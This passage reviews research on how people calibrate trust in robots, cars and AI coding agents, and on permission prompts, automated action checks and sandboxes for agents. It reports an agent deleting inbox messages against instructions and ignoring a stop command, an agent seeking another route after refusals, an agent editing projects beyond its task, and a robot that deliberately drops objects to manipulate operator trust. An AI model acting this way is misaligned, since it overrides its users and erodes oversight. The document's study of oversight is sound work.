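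These totals don't show whether overtrust caused any of the injuries. As in San Antonio, that depends on what the person expected. Someone who reached into a robot's path may have believed that it would stop, thought the power was off, or knowingly taken a risk to clear a jam. Sanders and colleagues call for more detailed accident descriptions. As with car crashes, the totals also lack a denominator, because they count injuries but not the hours people spent working near robots.

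### Trust on the factory floor

Workers can also trust a cobot too little. A worker who expects it to drop parts might fetch them by hand or leave the arm switched off, which Parasuraman and Riley would call disuse. This disuse injures nobody, so it wouldn't appear in accident records.

The handover experiments contain hints of how undertrust might begin. Some of HERB's users failed to pull a bottle free, then waited longer than necessary the next time. One participant worried that the robot would drive into her or hit her with its arm, and preferred it to stop farther away before reaching out. Some people who tested the weight rule tried several times to take a heavy object and could not. A worker who had that experience every morning might reasonably go back to fetching parts from the shelf without the robot.

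These people were working with an unfamiliar robot in a laboratory. Cakmak's participants each received eight drinks and Li's received 30 objects, which is less than a morning's work on an assembly line. Their reactions can't show whether workers come to overtrust a cobot after months without a mishap, or whether early doubts fade. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same workers over months and record how often they reach in early, stop the arm or do its job themselves. They would also need the arm's actual failure rate, because a worker who avoids an unreliable cobot has well-calibrated trust.

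There is little evidence from real deployments on these points, perhaps partly because close collaboration is less common than the word "cobot" suggests. *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction* distinguishes collaboration from two looser arrangements. In coexistence, a person occasionally passes a robot, for instance in a corridor. In cooperation, the robot might sort parts that a worker later uses. The two have to coordinate their actions on the same piece of work only in collaboration. In Slovakia, factories still mostly kept robots and people in separate workspaces, according to *Analysis of the Impact of Human–Cobot Collaborative Manufacturing Implementation*.

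## Methods for correcting an operator's trust

A worker who fetches parts by hand because a cobot once dropped some may trust it too little, while a driver who expects a car to brake for every stopped vehicle trusts it too much. In a 2020 theory of trust in human-robot teams, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues called raising trust that is too low "trust repair" and lowering trust that is too high "trust dampening". Some methods correct the operator's estimate of the machine's reliability. Others direct the operator's attention at the right moment or change what the robot does.

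### Showing how sure the machine is

Operators often know how reliable a machine is overall but not how reliable it is in the case in front of them. Suppose its advice is wrong 5% of the time in ordinary conditions, which make up four cases in five, and 30% of the time in the rest, or 10% overall. An uncaught error costs $30, and a check costs $4 and catches nine errors in ten. At the overall error rate, a check saves an average of $2.70, less than it costs, so an operator who knows only that rate never checks. In the difficult conditions, a check saves an average of $8.10. An operator who could tell when those conditions applied would check only then, and would be an average of $4.10 better off per check after paying for it.

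McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice building up on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, so the display may have helped them recover after following bad advice.

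*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. When a decision aid was wrong, pilots using it did worse than pilots without one, especially if it displayed commands instead of the aircraft's status.

Drivers can benefit from similar information. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues had 34 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car for 20 minutes while doing a visual search task on a tablet. One group also saw an animated heartbeat, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog reduced visibility. In thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

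Drivers with the display came within 2.8 seconds of a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it. They also swerved less sharply, but did not take over significantly sooner. When the fog thickened, they moved about a fifth of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, while the other group did not significantly change where they looked.

With the display, drivers reported more effort, spent 12% of their viewing time on the heartbeat before the takeover request, and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather. Kunze and colleagues report that an earlier display, which showed the car's uncertainty as seven bars (Helldin and colleagues, 2013), had the opposite effect on other tasks. Drivers with the bars could look away from the road for longer than drivers without them, yet took over faster.

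Both groups in the heartbeat experiment got a takeover request, so the result shows that the display made drivers readier to respond, not that it helped them notice a failure without a warning. The researchers had also tied the heartbeat's speed to the thickness of the fog and made the car fail when the fog was thickest. If the car had misread a clear scene instead, the display would have shown a slow, reassuring heartbeat.

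An uncertainty display can raise trust instead of lowering it. *Trust dampening and trust promoting* (Huang and Li, 2024) classes an experiment by Beller and colleagues as trust dampening because it told drivers when the automation was uncertain. But drivers who saw the display, a symbol of an uncertain face, trusted the system more than drivers who didn't. People may reasonably trust a machine more if they expect it to show when it is uncertain.

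### Alarms with degrees of certainty

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Designers usually make it sensitive so that it misses little, but this causes many false alarms, and operators start to ignore it. A graded alarm distinguishes probable problems from possible ones.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, had 44 students do arithmetic while an alarm system checked 100 containers of chemicals. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect.

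| System | Alert | Chance that the container was faulty | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four stages | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they failed to repair did not differ significantly between systems.

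In the four-stage system, the 34 yellow alerts included about six faulty containers, and students ignored nearly all of the alerts. That made sense in the experiment because students lost two points for either an unnecessary repair or a missed fault, so they did better to ignore any alert that was more likely wrong than right. In a real plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than an unnecessary repair, the same habit could be disastrous. Wiczorek and colleagues add that students may simply have treated yellow as green. If so, an ordinary alarm with a better-chosen threshold might work just as well.

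### Practice with failures

The students had also practised on 100 containers, with a sound after every wrong decision, and then learned the true odds for each kind of alert. Few operators get such thorough feedback, so graded alarms may guide people less well at work than in the study.

Training can let operators experience failures instead of only hearing about them. In the Volvo experiments, 28% of the drivers hit an object in their lane even though they had been told about failures. Experience may have more effect, since the drivers in Russell and colleagues' study paid more attention after the car had surprised them with one failure on a test track. The study does not show that they would catch the next failure.

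Training can't show rare failures at their true rate. If a car misses a hazard once every 100,000 miles, a driver who sees one staged failure in a 50-mile lesson has experienced failures at 2,000 times the normal rate. A driver who concludes that failures are that common may stop using a helpful system, while one who expects failures to look like the staged one may still miss a different kind.

### Apologies and promises

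A robot can also try to repair trust by talking. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner) tested this with 319 people in a simulated office. A robot led each of them to a meeting room, directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or follow the signs to another exit about as far away.

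Without any message, 71% of participants followed a robot that had taken the direct route, but only 24% followed one that had taken a roundabout route. Some of the roundabout robots apologised or promised to do better as soon as they reached the meeting room, which had no significant effect. When they gave the same kinds of message during the emergency, about as many people followed them as followed the direct robot. An empty speech bubble did not significantly help, so the messages did not work simply by attracting attention.

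Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "next time" does little to persuade people because there may be no next time, whereas "this time" refers to a decision the person is making now. The evidence that timing matters is firm only for promises. Apologies worked during the emergency but not before it, and the difference between the two timings was not statistically significant. The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results apply to people who noticed it.

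These messages raised reliance, but they gave people no reason to think the robot had become more reliable. Suppose half of all guide robots that get lost on the way to a meeting can still lead people to a fire exit. If they all make the same promise, hearing it should leave a person's estimate that the robot can find an exit at 50%. Following the robot did no harm in the experiment because its exit was as good as the marked one. If it had been heading for a dead end, the same promise would have led more people there.

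Some robots told participants, "This exit is closer." This also repaired trust, although the exit was not necessarily closer and participants did not try to check. Repairing trust makes it better calibrated only when the person had lost too much trust, or when the message contains true information about what the robot can do now.

### Cues at the moment of misplaced reliance

A permanent display needs constant attention, which *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes can increase workload. This is one reason researchers have turned to cues that appear only when needed. Driver-monitoring cameras also trigger alerts selectively, but based on where drivers look rather than whether they are relying on the car at the wrong time.

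Okamura and Yamada (2020) designed cues that respond to a person's reliance on a machine in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Their system infers overtrust when a person leaves a job to the machine that the person would do better. In an online experiment, participants flew a simulated drone over roads and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could inspect a photograph themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a storm began and its accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's reliability.

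During the storm, participants who chose automatic inspection saw a cue if they had also chosen it at either of the previous two checkpoints. The control group got no cue.

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
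| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The control group barely changed its behaviour, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the indicator. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. Okamura and Yamada think it worked best because it referred to the choice itself, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they are what one would expect from how often people inspected the photographs themselves. People who did so during the storm were right about 86% of the time. If they did 22% of the inspections and left the rest to the drone, overall accuracy should be about 58%. If they did 63%, it should be about 73%. The group with the written message also became significantly better than the control group at telling roads with potholes from roads without them.

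Participants may have obeyed the message without revising their opinion of the drone. That would still protect them, but only while the cues continued. The study also excluded 78 of its original 194 participants, which is another reason for caution. They had completed too few inspections, mostly because they had flown the drone off course.

The main drawback is that the system has to identify when the person would do better. The researchers could do this because they had set the drone's accuracy and designed the photographs. A drone that overestimated its own accuracy would give no cue when one was needed, just as automated review of an AI agent's actions can't flag a failure that the reviewer doesn't recognise. Manual inspection also took about 15 seconds instead of 10.

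### A robot that plans around trust

A robot can choose its actions with the operator's trust in mind, instead of giving the operator information. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Whenever the arm reached for an object, a person could let it continue or move the object themselves.

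The robot can't observe trust, so it keeps a probability for each level from 1 to 7. It raises the probabilities of the higher levels if the person lets it reach for the glass, and of the lower levels if they step in. It also uses a model, fitted to data from 222 people, of how trust rises after a success and falls after a failure. It then plans the sequence of actions with the highest expected score for the team. A planning problem with a hidden variable like this is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

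The team scores 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, −9 if it drops it and 0 if the person steps in. Let b be the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed. Letting it try is then worth 3b − 9(1 − b), or 12b − 9, to the person. In the model, the probability that the person lets it try is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(12b − 9)))

This gives 14% when b is 0.6 and 65% when b is 0.8.

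For example, a table might hold one bottle, worth 1 point, and one glass, with a robot that never drops anything. The person starts with b at 0.6 and always lets the robot take the bottle, since dropping it loses no points. Seeing the robot succeed raises b to 0.8. If the robot starts with the glass, the team's expected score is 0.14 × 3 points for the glass plus 1 for the bottle, or about 1.4. If it starts with the bottle, the expected score is 1 + 0.65 × 3, or about 2.9. The robot should therefore move the bottle first.

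Chen and colleagues compared a robot that planned this way with one that ignored changes in trust and started with the glass. With the planning robot, people stepped in to move the glass 31% less often in an online experiment with 201 participants, and 71% less often in a laboratory experiment with 20. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. The planning robot did better mainly by leaving the glass until people were ready to let the robot move it.

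In both experiments the robot always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. The researchers then simulated a robot that dropped the glass nine times in ten. The team loses 7.8 points on average if the person lets this robot try, so the person should step in. In the small example, with b at 0.8, the expected loss is about 5 points. If the robot first drops the bottle on purpose and b falls to 0.6, the expected loss is 1.1 points, but the team gives up the point for the bottle.

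Similarly, the simulated robot reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, it deliberately dropped the bottles before trying the glass. Its average score was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. However, the researchers had reduced the value of a bottle to 0.3 points, so dropping one lowered the score only slightly, and they did not test deliberate failure with people.

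The method also depends on how well the robot can predict people's decisions. A model that included trust fitted those decisions only slightly better than one without it, and it had more adjustable parameters, which make a better fit easier to achieve.

### Is it manipulation?

A robot that drops a bottle on purpose makes the operator falsely believe that it is bad at carrying bottles. The operator then makes a better decision about the glass, but for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect a robot to deceive them. The plan depends on this assumption, because an operator who knew the drop was deliberate would not take it as a sign of clumsiness. If the operator found out, the robot could lose their trust. Robinette and colleagues describe a trust game by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people forgave a partner's honest mistakes after a promise to do better,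 but not deliberate deception.

A defender could reply that the robot is serving the operator's own goal of keeping the glass unbroken, and that every calibration method is meant to change what the operator believes. An uncertainty display is one such method, and few people would call it manipulative.

This reply is convincing for a robot that moves the bottles first. The robot's successes are real evidence, and the order would still make sense to an operator who knew the reason for it. Honest calibration can also improve results. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a robot planned its actions so that it and its human partner could judge each other's intentions and capabilities more accurately, and both team performance and trust rose. The reply doesn't justify dropping bottles on purpose, because the robot could warn the operator about the glass instead. Chen's robot couldn't speak,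 but a warning light would have been enough.

Even real successes can mislead an operator if the robot chooses which ones the operator sees. A robot that is bad with glasses could carry bottles perfectly all morning and then reach for a glass. Chen's planner lost points for a broken glass, which discouraged this, but a designer who cared more about speed might penalise interventions instead. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar trust model to a person who supervises a robot and can take over. In that setting, taking over is the safeguard, and a robot rewarded for preventing takeovers could raise its score by building trust it did not deserve.

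Vinanzi and colleagues note that robots seldom use models of human trust to decide how to act, though researchers have recently begun to build robots that do.

### Which methods help people catch failures

People's own reports can't establish whether their trust is well calibrated. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that a direct test has to compare their trust with independent evidence of how the system performs. The pilots' confidence display and the written message about the drone have the best support, because people using them did better when the machine was unreliable. Graded alarms reduced unnecessary repairs but not missed faults. Nobody tested whether people who had accepted a robot's promise would notice its next mistake, and Chen's human participants encountered no mistakes.

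None of these methods improved only questionnaire scores. Russell's drivers became more watchful and Chen's participants stepped in less, though average trust ratings did not change in either case. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that research has not confirmed the common theory that an alarm's reliability affects people's responses by changing their trust. A change in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that a method will help operators catch failures.

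The successful displays and cues all depended on somebody knowing when the machine was likely to fail. Sometimes the manufacturer knows. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, so the car in San Antonio could have displayed a warning about this limit without estimating its own uncertainty. A permanent notice might have had little effect, since the drone pilots without cues kept relying on automatic inspection while an indicator showed how unreliable it had become. A message that appeared whenever the car passed 65 mph with BlueCruise on might have worked better.

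## People approving and reviewing the work of AI agents

A permission prompt appears when the operator has to make a decision, as a warning at 65 mph would have done in San Antonio, but prompts also appear for many harmless actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so a programmer could click through dozens of routine requests before a dangerous one arrived.

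### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a dangerous permission prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

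Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout the session.

Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Those six were 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with the 15% that testers blocked among those it caught, so the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too.

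The testers were not working on their own projects and lost nothing by approving a bad command. Programmers who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. The decline during sessions may also partly reflect that testers who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, and so account for more of the later ones. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in a post announcing that the automated check would become the default for most users. Clearly dangerous commands are probably the easiest kind for software to recognise, but they should have been easy for people too. Testers who knew they were being evaluated also had a reason to be careful.

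Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen between the two modes themselves, and some may approve each action by hand because they are working on something easy to damage, such as a live database.

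### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic argues that this high rate suggests many users click by reflex, a problem known as approval fatigue. That may be true, but the rate can't show it, because most requests are probably harmless and users should approve those.

Suppose 10,000 prompts include 20 for harmful actions, and two reviewers each reject 300 prompts. One rejects all 20 harmful actions and 280 harmless ones that the reviewer didn't want. The other rejects three harmful actions and 297 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the second reviewer lets 17 harmful actions through. A reviewer who rejected only the 20 harmful actions would approve 99.8%.

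The automated check has a high approval rate too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 10,000 real actions requested by Anthropic employees' agents, in which the check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. To find out whether people approve too much, researchers need to measure how many harmful requests they approve, as the test with the planted command did. Even that test does not separate overtrust from fatigue, because a tester may have believed that the agent's requests were safe or may have stopped reading them.

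Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want, whereas a command can be hard to read. People also seem to care more about what the agent does than how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used a model to analyse about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

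Part of the gap between 3% and 39% may arise because a plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it because of any one of them. If a plan had 16 steps and the user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would reject about 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Many rejections may also be requests for a different approach, so the rejection rate for plans does not measure how often people catch a dangerous one.

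### How developers decide what to check

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

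Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This makes sense if checking should depend on the possible loss. But it works only if people notice risky requests while skimming, and most of Anthropic's testers did not. People may also overestimate how carefully they read.

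The same researchers warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since people also approve requests because they are tired or in a hurry. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked. The researchers think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and people now leave agents running for hours, so not watching them matters more.

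Many of these developers took shortcuts when reviewing, such as treating the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, skimming its summaries, or taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Others were much stricter, especially with code that had to fit into a larger system.

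### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review code that has already passed its tests. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests missed. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

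In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so it barely indicated whether the code was right.

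| How far the review got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind. They relied on the required tests alone in only six tasks, so a failure to check explains few of the misses. More often they checked the wrong thing, such as by running the same example again or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Many checks could not have revealed the defect, so the detection probability, d in the rule for when checking is worthwhile, was low.

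People seem to need help choosing what to test more than reminders to check. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They were no more likely to check in the next three tasks, but the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, because more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better.

Programming skill also helped. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions linked expertise in the task to better results. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' sessions ended in a verified success. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same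 transcripts, so a user's confident tone could have influenced both ratings.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success may be enough to undo the effect.

The evidence for this is weak. Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between. Participants also fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If a correct task only cancelled the extra care, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%. The paper also gives an overall rate of 40% for defects after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13, and one more success in the smaller group would double its rate.

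The overall fix rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Participants may also have put in less effort than they would at work, as one said the tasks felt low stakes.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

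Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every action can stop a mistake at the approval prompt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If experienced users just trusted the agent too much, one would expect them to interrupt less. Over the last five months of 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

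But interruptions per turn can rise without users becoming more vigilant, because a longer turn gives them more chances to interrupt. If a user interrupts one action in 100, they have a 5% chance of interrupting a turn of five actions and about a 9% chance of interrupting a turn of nine. Anthropic's later analysis found that the agent took about five actions per turn with novices and 12 with experts, though expertise in a task is not the same as experience with the agent. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. It adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

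Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. About a third supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. As with car crashes, the data also lack a denominator, because nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to interrupt.

The data fit a sensible change of strategy at least as well as they fit overtrust, but they do not show that the new strategy works. In the silent-defect study, people experienced with agents were no better at finding defects, which is some reason to doubt that it does. Anthropic could learn more by planting harmless faults in the sessions of consenting users and comparing how many new and experienced users caught in their own projects.

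### How closely the results match those from robots and cars

| Result with AI agents | Nearest result with robots or cars | Match |
|---|---|---|
| People block fewer dangerous commands after many harmless prompts | Operators start to ignore alarms that are usually false | Close parallel |
| Developers trust an agent in a language they don't know | Drone operators sided with a robot they thought was the better judge | Close parallel |
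| Programmers miss defects in code that passes its tests | People in a maze followed a robot whose endless search looked thorough | Close parallel |
| Programmers are confident in faulty code | Volvo's drivers expected the car to avoid an object that it then hit | Loose analogy |
| People may find more defects just after a visible failure | Drivers watched the road more after a staged failure | Loose analogy |
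| Programming skill helps people find defects | Bainbridge argued that plant operators need manual skill to take over | Loose analogy |
| Experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt more | Robot operators switched modes when reliability dropped | Loose analogy |
| Users reject far more plans than single actions | None | No counterpart |
| An agent may look for another route after a refusal | None | No counterpart |

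Where the findings on robots and AI agents match closely, people lack a reason or a way to tell a bad case from the many good ones, whether they are supervising a robot or software. Where the match is looser, the situations differ mostly in how much time people had and what they could see. Volvo's drivers had three seconds and could see the object ahead of them, while the programmers had as long as they wanted but had to produce the evidence of a problem themselves.

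Experiments on takeover time are relevant to agents that run without prompts, but not to an agent waiting at one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She noticed the failure but could not take back control in time.

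The last row of the table comes from an interview in *Let the Agent Do It?* A developer who was debugging with an agent refused several of its requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Braking stops a car, but an agent whose command is rejected may try another way to reach the same goal, so the person rejecting it may need to rule out the goal as well as the command.

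### Fewer prompts

If people stop reading because they get too many prompts, showing them fewer might help. Yan tested three arrangements with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
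|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not lead people to block more of the unrequested actions. The model in the second arrangement referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. In the third arrangement, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People reported feeling in control under all three arrangements.

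Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants had no money or private data at stake. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes are too few to cause much fatigue, so reducing the number of prompts might still help a programmer who gets hundreds a day. Yan recruited some of the people in the third group later, without random assignment, but the difference remained in an analysis without them.

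People blocked a far larger share here than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, even though both were simulations. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which often reminded participants to be careful. The descriptions were in plain language, which may also have helped.

### Reviewing plans

Reviewing an agent's plan takes less effort than reviewing every action, and it can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal before it does any damage. But a reviewer cannot tell from the plan whether the agent will follow it or carry out each step correctly, so the developers who treated the plan as a record of the finished work could not learn from it what the agent had done.

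The 39% rejection rate is encouraging but indirect evidence. A better test would be to plant a harmful step in an otherwise sensible plan, as Anthropic's vendor planted a command in a prompt, and count how many people notice.

### Automated checks

The model that automatically checks actions in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the model to approve something. When the model blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

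The 89% result came from clearly dangerous commands. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, an earlier version missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

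Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, also looked for weaknesses in the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult to detect, so these figures do not indicate how often the check fails in ordinary use.

Users may watch the agent less closely because they know about the check, as Bainbridge might have predicted. If Anthropic's testers are typical, this would make little difference, because they caught only 5% of the commands the check missed. It would matter more for users who review carefully. Anthropic's engineers wrote that replacing careful manual approval with the check was arguably a step backwards, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

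The check helps most when it blocks a bad action without waiting for a person to decide. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every unrequested action but left the decision to people, who allowed nearly half of those actions.

### Restricted permissions

A sandbox is an environment that keeps an agent from reaching anything outside it. Like the force limits on a cobot, it does not depend on anyone paying attention. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in an isolated or controlled environment, which is reasonable if the isolation works.

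Sandboxes are inconvenient. According to Anthropic, users have to configure one for each new thing the agent needs to do, and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. People often choose convenience. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which an agent can use to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

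Restrictions also have to match the task. One developer asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to a whole workspace, and it changed other projects as well. Limiting its access to that project would have prevented this. No limit on access would have stopped an agent from writing the billing program that ignored refunds, because writing that program was its job.

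## Which findings still hold when the machine is more capable than its supervisor

The programmers who missed the ignored refunds could at least read the agent's code. Many people now use agents for work they could not have done themselves. Research on driving offers little direct evidence about these people, because drivers already know how to do the task that the car takes over.

The argument for applying the robotics findings to AI agents is that supervising an agent is much the same job as supervising a robot or a car. People who supervised reliable robots and cars often checked too little, noticed failures late and recovered badly, so people who supervise agents will probably have the same problems, and the same remedies should help.

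The findings about remedies need more support than the findings about problems. A reminder to watch the road helps only if the driver can recognise danger by looking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching a system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Most remedies from robotics also depend on the machine staying the same long enough for people to learn its weaknesses, and on it failing the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

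### Can the supervisor recognise a failure?

Drivers could usually see the hazard for themselves. The stopped Honda in San Antonio was in plain view, and recognising it took no special training. The drivers in Volvo's study also saw the object ahead, but did not realise in time that their car would not avoid it. The people in the maze who followed an endlessly searching robot were worse off, because they could see nothing that distinguished its failure from a thorough search.

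Supervisors of agents are often in the same position as the people in the maze. Programmers fixed fewer than half of the defects that the tests missed, mostly because their own checks could not have revealed the rest. Testers did even worse with clearly dangerous commands, but boredom may explain much of that.

The more an agent's abilities exceed its supervisor's, the harder it is for the supervisor to judge how the agent did a task, though they may still be able to judge the result. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know the programming language Go can't find a flaw in a Go program, but can see that a customer never got a refund, although only after the loss has happened.

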